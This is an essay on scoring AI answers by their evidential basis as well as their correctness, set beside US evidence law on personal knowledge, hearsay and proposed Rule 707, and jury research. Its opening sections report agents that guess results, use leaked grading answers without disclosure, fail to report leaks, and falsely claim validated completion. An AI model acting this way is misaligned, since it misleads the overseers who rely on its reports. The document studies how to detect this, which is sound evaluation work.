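# Judging AI answers by their evidential basis rather than their correctness

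## What is the basis of an answer, and how does it differ from being right?

The evidential basis of an answer is the evidence that produced or sustains it. By contrast, an answer is correct if it is true, whatever produced it. Tests of AI systems usually measure only correctness, but some older practices also assess the basis. A court can exclude true testimony if the witness did not perceive what they describe, and philosophers distinguish having good reasons for a belief from holding the belief because of those reasons. Anyone who checks an AI system's work must similarly choose whether to score only the answer or its basis as well.

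### One true answer, four ways of reaching it

A company has a suite of automated tests, small programs that each check one part of its software's behavior. One night the suite runs and every test passes. In the morning a manager asks an AI agent whether last night's tests passed, and the agent answers yes.

The answer is true, but the agent could have reached it in different ways. It may have run the tests itself during the night and read the results. Or a scheduled job may have run them, and the agent, without opening the log, answered from the general fact that suites like this one usually pass. The agent may have repeated the manager's own words, since the question began "Everything looked fine last night". Or it may have found "yes" listed as the expected answer in a file used to grade its work, which a developer had left where the agent could read it.

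Real agents have behaved in similar ways. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that could not complete a task, so they guessed, simulated the outcome or silently switched to another source, then answered confidently without mentioning the problem. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 (a system card is a developer's safety report on a model, published with it) includes tests that come close to each of the poor routes. One test asks the model to run code or read a file without giving it a tool to do so. Mythos 5 avoided inventing a result in 87% of cases and the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 in 95%, on prompts that Anthropic had chosen because an older model failed them. In another test, the user quotes a colleague's subtly wrong command. Mythos 5 was more likely than Opus 4.8 to run the command first and correct itself afterwards, while Opus 4.8 tended to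 check the documentation. A third test leaves answers where the agent may find them by accident. Mythos 5 was told to report any leak, but failed to do so in about a quarter of the episodes in which it had seen one.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a later version, Mythos 5.1, was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it had completed a task. It was still about as likely as earlier models to use leaked answers in its coding environment without telling the user, except for Opus 5, which did so considerably more often.

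### How a language model comes by an answer

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Training on an enormous body of text sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. Trained-in knowledge, which researchers usually call parametric knowledge, is whatever the model can state from its weights without consulting a document. This includes the capital of Germany, but not the results of tests run last night, after training ended. It also includes how test suites generally turn out, which is enough for the model to answer confidently that last night's tests passed. An agent is a language model that can also act, because a surrounding program carries out the commands the model writes, such as opening a file or starting the test suite, and adds the results to the text the model works from.

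In retrieval-augmented generation, a search step fetches passages that look relevant to the question, and the model writes its answer with those passages in its input. The model often cites documents for its statements. A cited statement may still come from knowledge the model learned in training, which it can use even when it has the passages, though readers naturally assume the statement came from the cited document.

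*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two documents, one stating that Germany's capital is Berlin and one praising Berlin's nightlife. Asked for the capital, a model may take "Berlin" from the first document and cite it, or it may produce "Berlin" from its weights and then cite the same document because it agrees. The printed answer is the same in both cases. Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalization for producing an answer first and attaching a plausible source afterwards. In a cruder case, the model cites the nightlife document only because it contains "Berlin". Some systems are designed to post-rationalize, in that the model writes its whole answer and a separate search then looks for documents to cite for it.

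A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model used the document to produce the statement. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Separating these conditions makes it easier to describe a case they also recognize, in which a document shaped the answer but does not contain what the answer asserts.

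### Truth, support and use

For any claim an AI makes, we can therefore ask whether it is true, whether some available source supports it, and whether that source helped produce it. A source supports a claim if the source, read by itself, gives good reason to accept the claim, even if no one used it. The AI used a source if the source helped cause its answer. In the example, the obvious source is the output of the test run, which is in a log that the agent could open.

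| How the agent came to answer yes | Is the answer true? | Does the test output support it? | Did the test output produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the tests and read the results | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recalled that such tests usually pass | Yes | Yes | No |
| Repeated what the user said | Yes | Yes | No |
| Read the expected answer in a grading file | Yes | Yes | No |

A manager who opens the log will see that the agent's "yes" was correct, but can't tell from the log whether the agent had read it before answering.

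The sources the agents actually used may give their answers some support. A history of passes is some reason to expect another. If the suite passes on nineteen nights out of twenty, an agent that says yes out of habit is right 95% of the time, but it would also say yes on the night the suite fails. The value of the manager's remark as evidence depends on what the manager knows, which is presumably not much, since the manager is asking.

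The grading file is a harder case. If it is extremely reliable, it supports the claim, and it certainly produced the claim, so an answer that names the file as its source passes every test. But the agent should not have read the file, and there won't be one in ordinary use. In *GroundEval*, Flynt (2026) calls such answers "state-invalid correct", meaning that they are true but the agent reached them from evidence that breaks the limits of the task. In one of Flynt's examples, an agent answers an engineer's question from a customer record that only the sales team may open. In another, an agent searches only one of the places where an incident report could be, then says that nobody wrote one.

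An answer can also be wrong when its basis is good. Suppose the program that writes the log has a bug and leaves one failure out of its summary. An agent runs the suite, reads the summary and reports that everything passed. Its answer is false, even though it used a good source properly.

A claim can also lack support, and sometimes the record contradicts it. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with the record of what the agents had done. A Qwen3.6 model reported that the web-research agent it had built was complete and validated and that every citation resolved, even though a judge had found no matching citations one round earlier. The record contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

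### What an overseer can tell from a single run

An overseer is the person or system that grades, accepts or rejects an AI's answers. It may be a manager, a benchmark's scoring script, or another language model acting as a judge. An overseer with an answer key can determine whether an answer is correct. A log of the AI's actions also lets the overseer check how the AI arrived at that answer.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives rules for reading such logs. A coding agent counts as having run tests if it called a standard test program or ran a Python script of checks that writes no files to the project's repository. It counts as having claimed success if one of its last three messages states success and the closing message does not hedge. *DeReAct* (2026) uses a language model as the judge. The model reads the agent's whole record without seeing the reference answer. It assesses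 whether the final answer follows from information in the record, whether that information came from the sources the question required, and whether the agent admitted to guessing.

Procedures like these can assess fairly well whether the evidence supports an answer, but they can only partly determine whether the agent used that evidence. An agent can run the tests, see them pass and answer yes, even though it would have answered yes regardless of the result.

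Zhang and Li (2026) turn this worry into a short proof in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* For any run in which an agent works through some data and gives an answer, one can always describe two agents that take the same steps and give the same answer, but only one of which would change its answer if the data changed. A grader who sees only the original run sees the same thing for both agents, so must give them the same score. Whether an answer came from the evidence depends on what the agent would have answered had the evidence been different, and someone has to change the evidence to find out.

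Using biological datasets, Zhang and Li asked an agent the same question after removing the relevant evidence and again after altering it to contradict the expected answer. In one run, they asked which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The correct answer was PECAM1, which they had deleted from the data. The agent noted that the gene was missing but still answered PECAM1, as "the only option left", and the benchmark gave it full marks.

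On a small sample of 18 questions, agents built on Claude models were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% of the time without it. Their score fell to 41% when Zhang and Li credited a right answer only if the agent also changed or qualified it when the evidence was removed and switched to the other answer when the evidence was reversed. In some of the cases that lost credit, the agent kept its answer when the evidence was removed but switched when it was reversed, as one would expect of an agent that rules out the other options. In others, it kept its answer both times, which looks like recall. An agent that already knows the answer can still get credit, as long as it responds to the data it is given.

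An answer with a poor basis can be right by luck, just as it can be right through prior knowledge. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, gave a language model small tables in which one value that could change the answer was missing, along with a tool to look it up. Each table had two hidden completions, one that made the model's answer right and one that made it wrong, and the model could see nothing that distinguished them. In one experiment with 64 such cases, the model gave 21 firm answers without the evidence to back them, of which ten were wrong and eleven were right. An overseer with an answer key would have caught only the ten wrong answers, although the model had made the same mistake in all 21. Bronder's detection rule instead tries every value the missing entry could take, without using the key, and flags a firm answer if those values lead to different correct answers.

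### Two versions of the proposal

Developers also oversee models during training, on a much larger scale. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make attempts like the highly rewarded ones more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so the agent that ran the tests and the agent that read the grading file receive the same reward. Developers now train search agents with outcome rewards, which *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) describes as a signal that "pays them for getting the answer right".

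People can mean two different things when they propose that overseers score the basis of an answer as well as its correctness.

On one version, the overseer scores the basis as evidence of whether this answer is correct, when there is no key to check against, or whether the agent's future answers will be. The morning after a test failure, the agent that read the test output will answer no, while the agent that relied on habit will answer yes again. A basis score is then useful only to the extent that it predicts correctness, which is an empirical question. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) discusses a similar case, in which a language model judges an answer after seeing the reasoning behind it. The paper notes that correct reasoning often goes with a correct answer, but flawed reasoning does not imply a wrong one. It adds that a judge unable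 to tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to assess the reasoning reliably either, since that means verifying many steps instead of one result.

In the other version, the overseer scores the basis for its own sake. A true answer without a good basis is then defective, even if the overseer already knows it is true and will never ask the agent anything again. The manager wanted the agent to report what the tests showed, and an agent that copied "yes" from a grading file did not do that.

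The same scoring rule can be used to judge an answer's basis for its own sake or only as a guide to future errors. For questions about whether something is absent, Flynt recommends giving the answer 30% of the weight and the search behind it 70%, so a correct "no" from an agent that did not search earns at most 0.30. Flynt calls a true answer from improper evidence a failure of validity, which sounds like scoring the basis for its own sake, but a company that cared only about next month's errors could use the same weights.

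The versions disagree when a poor basis is also reliable. Suppose the test suite has passed every night for three years. An agent that answers yes from habit will be right almost as often as one that opens the log. An overseer who scores the basis for its own sake will still mark the habitual answer down every morning. An overseer who scores the basis only as a predictor has little reason to do so, unless missing a rare failure does enough harm to outweigh the mornings when habit was right.

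## Why can a court refuse testimony that is true?

Nobody at a trial can look up whether a traffic light was red, so judges decide what a jury may hear partly by how each witness came to know it. In US federal courts, the basic requirement for ordinary witnesses is Rule 602 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, which Congress enacted in 1975. A witness may testify to a matter only if there is evidence "sufficient to support a finding that the witness has personal knowledge" of it. A witness without it can't testify to the fact, even if they are right.

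### Personal knowledge

A witness has personal knowledge of a fact if they perceived it. The drafting committee's note to the rule quotes a standard treatise, which says that a witness to something the senses can detect "must have had an opportunity to observe, and must have actually observed the fact". A pedestrian who was looking at their phone at the crossing had the opportunity to observe but did not.

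Personal knowledge is usually easy to prove. The lawyer who calls the witness asks where the witness was standing and whether they could see the light. The answers are normally enough, because Rule 602 allows the witness's own testimony to prove personal knowledge.

The judge doesn't have to believe those answers. The drafters described Rule 602 as a special application of Rule 104(b), which covers evidence that is relevant only if some other fact is true. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the judges and lawyers who now draft changes to the rules, explains the standard using a 1988 Supreme Court case, *Huddleston v. United States*. The judge decides only whether a jury could reasonably find the fact more likely than not. Suppose a witness named Ben swears that he saw the light, and two neighbors swear that he was at home. Even if the judge thinks Ben is lying, a reasonable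 jury could believe him, so he testifies.

Lawyers distinguish admissibility, which is whether the jury hears the testimony at all, from weight, which is how much the jury relies on it. If Ben says "I think it was red" because he is unsure about something he saw, his hesitation affects only the weight. The drafters wrote that personal knowledge "is not an absolute" and may consist of what a witness "thinks he knows from personal perception". The opposing lawyer can question Ben about his doubts in cross-examination. But "I think" sometimes means "I assume". If Ben thinks the light was red because it is usually red at that hour, he is like the agent that reported a successful test run because such runs usually succeed, and the judge should sustain an objection.

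A court can refuse true testimony because the judge rules on its foundation, meaning the showing that the witness perceived the matter, without deciding whether the testimony is true. If Ben guessed, he can't testify about the light, whether he guessed right or wrong. Bronder's detection rule for language models likewise doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

Rule 602 also allows plenty of false testimony. A witness who lies about having seen an event will satisfy it, and so will an honest witness who misremembers. Courts rely on the oath, cross-examination and the jury's judgment to deal with both. The rule is therefore quite a weak test of evidential basis. It mostly excludes witnesses who admit that they did not perceive the fact, or whose account makes that plain. An overseer who copied the rule exactly would accept an AI's statement that it had read the log, unless no reasonable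 person could believe the statement.

### Two ways to say that the light was red

Suppose Ben was in a shop when two cars collided outside. His friend Ann was on the pavement and told him afterwards that the light had been red. At trial, one driver's lawyer calls Ben as a witness to persuade the jury that the light was red.

If Ben says "The light was red", the other lawyer can object under Rule 602 because Ben did not see the light. He may trust Ann completely, and she may be right, but he has no personal knowledge of the light's color.

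If Ben instead says "Ann told me the light was red", Rule 602 no longer bars his testimony, because he heard Ann say it and so has personal knowledge of her remark. The objection is now hearsay, which Rule 801 defines as a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers as evidence that its content is true. Rule 802 makes hearsay inadmissible unless another rule or a statute allows it. According to the note to Rule 602, the rule does not govern a witness who repeats a statement they heard, but it does stop them from testifying to the statement's subject matter.

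The hearsay objection depends on what the lawyer wants to prove. Suppose Ann had been in the passenger seat and Ben had heard her tell the driver that the light was red. A lawyer could offer her words to show that she had warned the driver. The warning would matter even if Ann had been mistaken about the light, so her words would not be hearsay for that purpose.

If the lawyer does want to prove the color of the light, the simplest way is to call Ann. She can testify under oath, and the other side can ask how far away she was and whether the sun was in her eyes. The rule also has many exceptions, including one for remarks people make under the stress of a startling event. If Ann had shouted "He's going through a red!" as the car passed, Ben could probably repeat it in court. Whether excluding other secondhand statements leads to better verdicts is a separate, empirical question.

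The objection is weaker when the person who made the statement is in court. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Committee Meeting Minutes* (2025), an amendment to Rule 801 that would admit any witness's earlier inconsistent statements was on course to take effect on December 1, 2026, subject to final approvals. Under the amendment, if Ann told Ben that the light was red and then testified that it was green, the jury could use her earlier statement as evidence of the color, not only as a reason to doubt her.

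### Opinions, and the exception for experts

Witnesses report what they saw and heard, but they also give opinions, such as that a car was going fast or that a man seemed drunk. Rule 701 allows an ordinary witness to give an opinion if it is rationally based on the witness's own perception, helps the jury, and does not rest on scientific, technical or other specialized knowledge.

Rule 701 comes closer than Rule 602 to requiring that the witness's perception helped produce the testimony. Suppose Ben watched a driver climb out of a car and thought nothing of it, then read in a newspaper that the driver was drunk and believed it. Ben can describe how the driver moved and spoke, because he has personal knowledge of that. But his opinion that the driver was drunk came from the newspaper, so it fails Rule 701.

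Expert testimony under Rule 703 is a large exception to Rule 602. An expert may base an opinion on facts that someone told them about, and those facts need not be admissible if experts in the field would reasonably rely on that kind of information. An engineer who was a thousand miles away on the day of the crash can study the traffic signal's records, interview the technician who maintains it, and testify that the light was red, even though Ben, who was thirty feet away, can't.

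In exchange, the engineer has to satisfy Rule 702. The engineer must be qualified, and the party calling them must persuade the judge of four things:

- the expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods;
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The standard of proof is also higher for the engineer. The judge must personally find that each requirement is more likely than not to be met, whereas for Ben the judge decides only whether a jury could reasonably find that he saw the light. A 2023 amendment wrote the higher standard into Rule 702, partly because many courts had been treating the requirements as questions of weight and leaving them to the jury, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. The committee now proposes to write the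 same standard into Rule 104(a), as the default whenever a judge decides whether evidence is admissible. The proposal makes an exception where a rule provides otherwise, so the low threshold in Rule 602 would presumably remain. It is open for comment until February 15, 2027, according to the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana's *Proposed Rules Amendments Published for Public Comment Until Feb. 15, 2027*.

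Rule 703 strictly limits when an expert may disclose inadmissible facts to the jury, to keep parties from using experts to get hearsay before it. In criminal cases, the Constitution adds another limit. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), a forensic expert testified to a positive drug test by relying on another analyst's report and telling the jury what it said. The Supreme Court held that disclosing the absent analyst's formal statements violated the defendant's right to confront witnesses, even if the stated purpose was only to explain the expert's opinion. Lower courts disagree about whether an expert may still rely on such a report without disclosing it, though the committee's consultant found that most don't allow it. The committee postponed any change to Rule 703 because it expected the Supreme Court to settle the matter.

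### Why machine output fits badly

In the earlier example, a manager asks an AI agent whether last night's tests passed. If the software later fails and a customer sues, the manager might testify, "The agent told me that the tests had passed." The manager has personal knowledge of the reply from reading it. A human engineer's reply would be hearsay if offered to prove that the tests passed. But Rule 801 defines a statement as something a *person* asserts, so an AI's reply does not obviously count. Rule 701 hardly applies because the manager isn't offering their own opinion, and nobody has called an expert. The jury may therefore hear the agent's "yes" without learning whether the agent ran the tests, guessed, or repeated what the manager had said.

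Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, describes a gap in the rules of evidence in the abstract of a forthcoming article, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). He thinks the existing rules can handle forgeries and experts who use AI tools, but that no rule squarely stops a non-expert, such as a police officer, from telling the jury that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

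Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude evidence if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value, though this leaves much to each judge's discretion. Rule 901 requires the party offering an item to show that it is what they say it is. For the output of a process, they can do this by showing that the process "produces an accurate result". But as the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules points out, the threshold for authenticity is much lower than for reliability. Under Rule 902, a party can even authenticate computer output with a written certificate, but proof that a printout came from a facial recognition program doesn't show that the program recognizes faces well.

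The committee's example is a person who "pressed the button" on such a program and has no idea how it works. The committee considers the hearsay rule a poor tool for this case because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. This reasoning is not entirely convincing, because the hearsay rule also applies to the statements of dead people, who can't be cross-examined either. Perhaps the committee means that the rule pushes parties to bring the speaker to court when they can, which would never be possible with a machine. Rule 801's definition of a statement seems a stronger reason to think the current hearsay rule does not apply.

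The committee compares an AI to an expert instead. A flaw in a program may be hidden from a jury, much like a flaw in an expert's method, and Rule 702 already requires judges to examine experts' methods. The rule also applies when an expert uses an AI tool to reach a conclusion. A party shouldn't be able to avoid that requirement by presenting the AI's output to the jury without an expert.

Bellin would change the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. The officer's report of what ChatGPT concluded would then be inadmissible unless an exception applied. One advantage is that judges already know hearsay law well, and Bellin calls the framework "surprisingly well-suited" to AI. But some of the exceptions would need rethinking. Courts admit what people say in sudden shock partly because shock leaves little time to invent a lie, and there is no obvious equivalent for a language model.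 The exception for routine business records looks more promising because it depends largely on how an organization makes and keeps its records.

### Draft Rule 707

The committee chose the expert route and, in spring 2025, approved a proposed Rule 707 for public comment. Its parent body, the Standing Committee, agreed that June, and the text came out in August. As Mondaq's *New Evidence Rule 707 Would Set Standards for AI Generated Courtroom Evidence* quotes it, the rule would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert and the evidence "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness". A court could then admit the evidence only if it met the four requirements of Rule 702.

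The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments (*Evidence Rules Agenda Book*, 2026). The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed proposed Rule 707 because AI output often functions like expert testimony (*Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707*). The American Bar Association opposed it as redundant, arguing that the expert rules already cover sophisticated computer analysis (LexVisio, *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*, 2026). That objection has some force when an expert testifies, but the committee drafted the rule for cases without expert testimony.

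A few commenters wanted to wait because they saw no problem yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied, in effect, that parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Another objection, in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026), was that the rule would force judges to apply language written for human experts to models and algorithms, and that the committee should instead write standards specifically for machines. The committee worries that separate standards would subject the same AI evidence to different rules depending on whether an expert testified.

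Commenters also disagreed about whether AI evidence should ever be admitted without an expert to explain it. Some said it never should. Others thought that unbiased validation tests might be enough, or that AI might one day validate itself. In May 2026 the committee settled on a redraft that fell between these positions.

| | Published in August 2025 | Redrafted in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence covered | Machine-generated evidence offered without an expert | A product of artificial intelligence offered without an expert |
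| Exempt | Output of simple scientific instruments | Facts that a court may accept without proof |
| Requirements | The four in Rule 702, by reference | The same four, written out |
| How to meet them | Not specified | Ordinarily an expert who explains how the system reliably produced the evidence; other proof only "in exceptional circumstances" |
| Notice to the other side | Not required | Reasonable notice required |

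The redraft uses a 2020 statute's definition of artificial intelligence, a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The rule would apply only to output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a human, so it should exclude most thermostats, even though the definition might cover them if read literally.

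In the note to the redraft, the committee lists what a judge would normally consider, including whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it. The judge would also consider what records the system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. These last two questions come closest to addressing how the system produced a particular answer, while the others concern its general performance.

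The note is stricter about systems that nobody can explain. A judge should usually find that the party offering the output has not shown that the method is reliable. But the party can overcome this by calling an expert to describe how developers trained the system and to show, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low.

So under the redraft, a good track record could make up for an unexplained answer, which fits the view that a basis matters because it predicts correctness. Rule 602 doesn't give ordinary witnesses that option. A commuter who has seen the light red at 8:15 on 99 mornings out of 100 can describe that pattern to the jury, but can't testify that it was red on a morning when they weren't there.

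Even if an AI's output passed these tests, the committee remained uneasy about the lack of cross-examination. A jury can watch an expert struggle with a hard question, whereas with a machine the other side could offer studies of its errors or show that it had given inconsistent answers. The committee therefore suggests that judges consider telling jurors that machine-generated evidence can be wrong and that they shouldn't assume it is reliable merely because a machine produced it.

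### No rule yet

The changes in the redraft were large enough to require a second round of public comment, but on May 7, 2026 the committee decided not to ask for one yet. The members preferred to have technologists and lawyers examine the draft at the fall meeting, and to reconsider whether the courts needed a new rule.

That meeting took place in Boston on October 15. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it opened with a panel on deepfakes, fabricated recordings and images that pass for real ones. Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI, told the committee she did not expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI images in the future. Devin Norder of Meta said that people can't distinguish the output of recent models from authentic material.

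Deepfakes raise a different problem from the one Rule 707 addresses, because the party offering one presents it as a genuine recording, not as AI output. The committee has a separate working draft for them, Rule 901(c). A party who alleges a deepfake would first have to offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to find fabrication. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

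A witness's word would ordinarily not be enough at that second stage. Today, someone who was present can usually authenticate a video by saying that it shows what happened. The committee worries that such a person may sincerely mistake a good fake for the real thing. Its reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of eight kinds of evidence that could support an allegation of fabrication. By Brinsa's count, at most two concern anything a person could see or hear in the item itself. The rest include missing metadata, gaps in the record of who held the file, and other evidence that contradicts the item.

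The committee has held back this draft too, because courts have reported so few cases. Only fifteen of the 931 federal judges who responded to a survey said that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. As Brinsa notes, the survey could not count fakes that nobody challenged.

It is unclear whether the Boston meeting decided anything about Rule 707. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project, amid concerns about the burden on litigators and how to define AI. Even if officials revive the project, a draft published in August 2027 would probably not bind any court until December 2029, because federal rule changes usually take effect a little over two years after publication.

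## Do rules that exclude evidence by its source lead to better verdicts?

Nobody has shown that rules excluding evidence by its source lead to better verdicts. Courts can rarely check a verdict against the truth, so researchers have mostly studied instead whether jurors give secondhand evidence more weight than it deserves. In most experiments, they don't. But lawyers also defend exclusion on other grounds, some of which would hold even if jurors weighed all evidence perfectly.

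### What can go wrong in a secondhand report

In the earlier example, Ann told Ben that a traffic light was red. Her report could mislead him in four ways. She may have looked at the wrong light (perception), or seen the right one but misremembered it (memory). She may have lied to protect one of the drivers (sincerity). Or she may have said "it was red" about a car, and Ben thought she meant the light (wording).

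Laurence Tribe, a Harvard law professor, arranged these weaknesses as a triangle in a 1974 article. A listener has to infer the speaker's belief from the speaker's words, which fails if the speaker is insincere or unclear, and then infer the fact from the belief, which fails if the speaker saw or remembered badly. *Testing Tribe's Triangle* (Sevier, 2015) explains that hearsay makes the jury go through both steps twice, once for Ben and once for Ann, although the lawyers can question only Ben.

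Kovera, Park and Penrod (1992), in *Jurors' Perceptions of Eyewitness and Hearsay Evidence*, measured how much detail is lost as an account passes from a witness to a second person. Three graduate students watched a lawyer meet his client in two scenes from the film *Anatomy of a Murder*, then described the meetings on video. They correctly reported 30 details after a day, 20 after two days and 11 after a week. Six other students each watched one of these recordings and later answered the same questions. They averaged 13 correct details after a day and fewer than five after a week. They invented very little, so the errors in retelling were mainly omissions.

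These weaknesses justify giving a report less weight, but they don't obviously justify keeping it from the jury. Ann could have all four even if she testified herself. Sevier (2023) points out in *Evidence-Based Hearsay* that courts admit biased witnesses, experts who contradict each other and unreliable eyewitnesses, and trust jurors to weigh their testimony. Anyone who wants to exclude hearsay has to explain why it should be treated differently.

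### The missing cross-examination

One argument for excluding hearsay is that nobody can cross-examine the original speaker. In 1603 the English Crown tried Sir Walter Raleigh for treason, relying on a confession by his alleged co-conspirator, Lord Cobham, who was imprisoned nearby. Raleigh believed that Cobham had taken it back and asked the Crown to produce him, but the Crown refused. Its only live witness was a boat pilot, who said that a man in Lisbon had told him Raleigh and Cobham would cut the king's throat, and the jury convicted Raleigh in under fifteen minutes.

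Raleigh's inability to cross-examine Cobham was a serious loss, because he could have asked whether Cobham stood by the confession and what he hoped to gain from it. But when the original speaker is dead, excluding the statement only leaves the jury with less information, since cross-examination is impossible either way. American law also admits statements without cross-examination under nearly thirty exceptions to the hearsay rule, and Sevier doubts the psychology behind several of them. He doubts the exception for startled remarks, for example, because people can lie very quickly and some experiments suggest that stress distorts what they notice. Sevier acknowledges that research on the exceptions is thin.

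Cross-examination can also matter as a courtesy owed to the accused, whether or not it makes verdicts more accurate. In an experiment modeled on Raleigh's trial, Sevier had participants read that a nobleman accused the defendant, either in court or through a sworn confession. Of the 122 participants whose answers Sevier used, 52.5% of those who read about the accusation in court were dissatisfied with the trial, compared with 90.2% of those who read about the confession. Among the dissatisfied participants in the confession group, 65.5% objected mainly to unfairness rather than to the risk of a wrong verdict.

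Sevier would therefore exclude secondhand statements that accuse a party of wrongdoing and normally admit other secondhand statements. In a pilot study of a murder trial, participants rated the procedure's fairness at 4.66 out of 7 when the defendant's brother-in-law accused him in court and 3.44 when an informant repeated the accusation. They rated it at 5.09 when a phone company employee presented cell tower records that another person had prepared. This fits the proposal, but the phone records differ from the brother-in-law's story in other ways. For example, people may trust a phone company more than a relative who has disappeared.

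Participants in Kovera and colleagues' study were as satisfied with the evidence when they heard a good hearsay witness as when they heard none. Only poor hearsay lowered their ratings. This may be because the hearsay was added to a live eyewitness's testimony, whereas in Sevier's treason trial it replaced the accuser's. If so, the accuser's absence bothers people more than the presence of hearsay.

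### Making parties bring the original witness

In *The Best Evidence Principle* (1988), the American evidence scholar Dale Nance defends exclusion for its effect on lawyers. Nance argues that many rules of evidence make most sense as pressure on the parties to bring the best evidence they reasonably can. A lawyer who can win with Ben's version has little reason to look for Ann, and even less if Ann would hesitate under questioning. Excluding Ben's version makes the lawyer find her. The argument applies even if jurors aren't gullible, because even a perfect jury can weigh only what the parties present.

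This argument supports a narrower rule than the American one, though. If Ann has died or can't be found, excluding her statement can't push anyone to produce better evidence, because there is none. Under the American rule, her statement is still hearsay, and courts admit it only if an exception covers it.

Jurors may also create some of the pressure on lawyers to call the original witness. In another of Sevier's experiments, a customer saw a theft and phoned the emergency services. Participants rated the strength of the identification at 5.51 out of 7 when the customer testified. When the phone operator repeated the customer's words instead, the rating fell to 4.69 if the customer had since died, and to 3.83 if the prosecutor had kept the customer away because cross-examination would go badly. A lawyer who expects this reaction has a good reason to call the witness. But Sevier's participants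 learned why the customer was missing, and a real prosecutor wouldn't volunteer that. The other side would have to find out and tell the jury, or call the customer itself.

### Do jurors overvalue hearsay?

The most common modern defense of the rule is that jurors would believe hearsay too readily. Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos tested this in 1991 by giving mock jurors trial transcripts that varied in the strength of the hearsay and of the other evidence. The jurors said strong hearsay mattered more to their decision than weak hearsay, but they were no more likely to convict when the transcript contained strong hearsay than when it contained none.

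Miene, Park and Borgida (1992) showed people a videotaped trial with circumstantial evidence alone, with an added eyewitness, or with an added hearsay witness. The two witnesses gave almost the same facts. The eyewitness nearly doubled the conviction rate, while the hearsay witness raised it by only 4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If anything, these jurors seem to have undervalued the hearsay.

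Kovera and colleagues used their recordings to test whether jurors can also tell good hearsay from bad. They asked 162 students to judge whether the lawyer in the film had made up a defense for his client. All the students watched an eyewitness, and 130 also watched a hearsay witness. They rated the eyewitnesses' testimony as more accurate than the hearsay witnesses' (5.36 against 4.19) and more useful (6.42 against 4.0). They also rated hearsay witnesses who testified after a day as more accurate than those who testified after a week, although nobody told them how long the witnesses had waited.

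The jurors did not make the same distinction among eyewitnesses, even though the best reported nearly three times as many correct details as the worst. Earlier research also found that jurors are poor at spotting unreliable eyewitnesses. Still, this experiment used only one eyewitness for each delay, so a forgetful eyewitness who came across well could have hidden a difference. The quality of the hearsay did not affect the verdicts.

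Later experiments looked at what jurors respond to. In 2015, Sevier found that mock jurors discounted flawed testimony by about the same amount whether the flaw lay with the witness in court or with the absent speaker. In 2023, Sevier varied the number of retellings. The 156 participants read a shop employee's account of seeing a thief jump over the counter, either directly or through one, two or three other people.

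| Who told the court | Rated strength of the evidence (out of 7) |
|---|---|
| The employee who saw the theft | 4.09 |
| The manager, who heard it from the employee | 3.23 |
| The owner, who heard it from the manager | 2.88 |
| The owner's business partner, who heard it from the owner | 2.15 |

The main evidence that jurors sometimes fail to discount hearsay comes from studies of child abuse cases. *The believability of hearsay testimony in a child sexual assault trial* (1997) reports two experiments in which an adult repeated the account of a girl aged 4, 6 or 14. The adult's testimony raised the defendant's perceived guilt about as much as the girl's own testimony did. Other studies of such cases found that mock jurors did discount hearsay, as they usually do. In Ross, Lindsay and Marsil (1999), they convicted more often when the child testified than when her mother did.

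In child abuse cases, an interviewer may sincerely report that a child accused a parent spontaneously, when the interviewer's own leading questions produced the accusation. The jury hears the accusation but not the questions. Sevier reviewed the research and concluded that jurors don't allow enough for information that hearsay leaves out in this way. They are also bad at using hearsay for a limited purpose, such as to show a witness's state of mind, and the evidence is mixed on whether they can ignore it when a judge tells them to.

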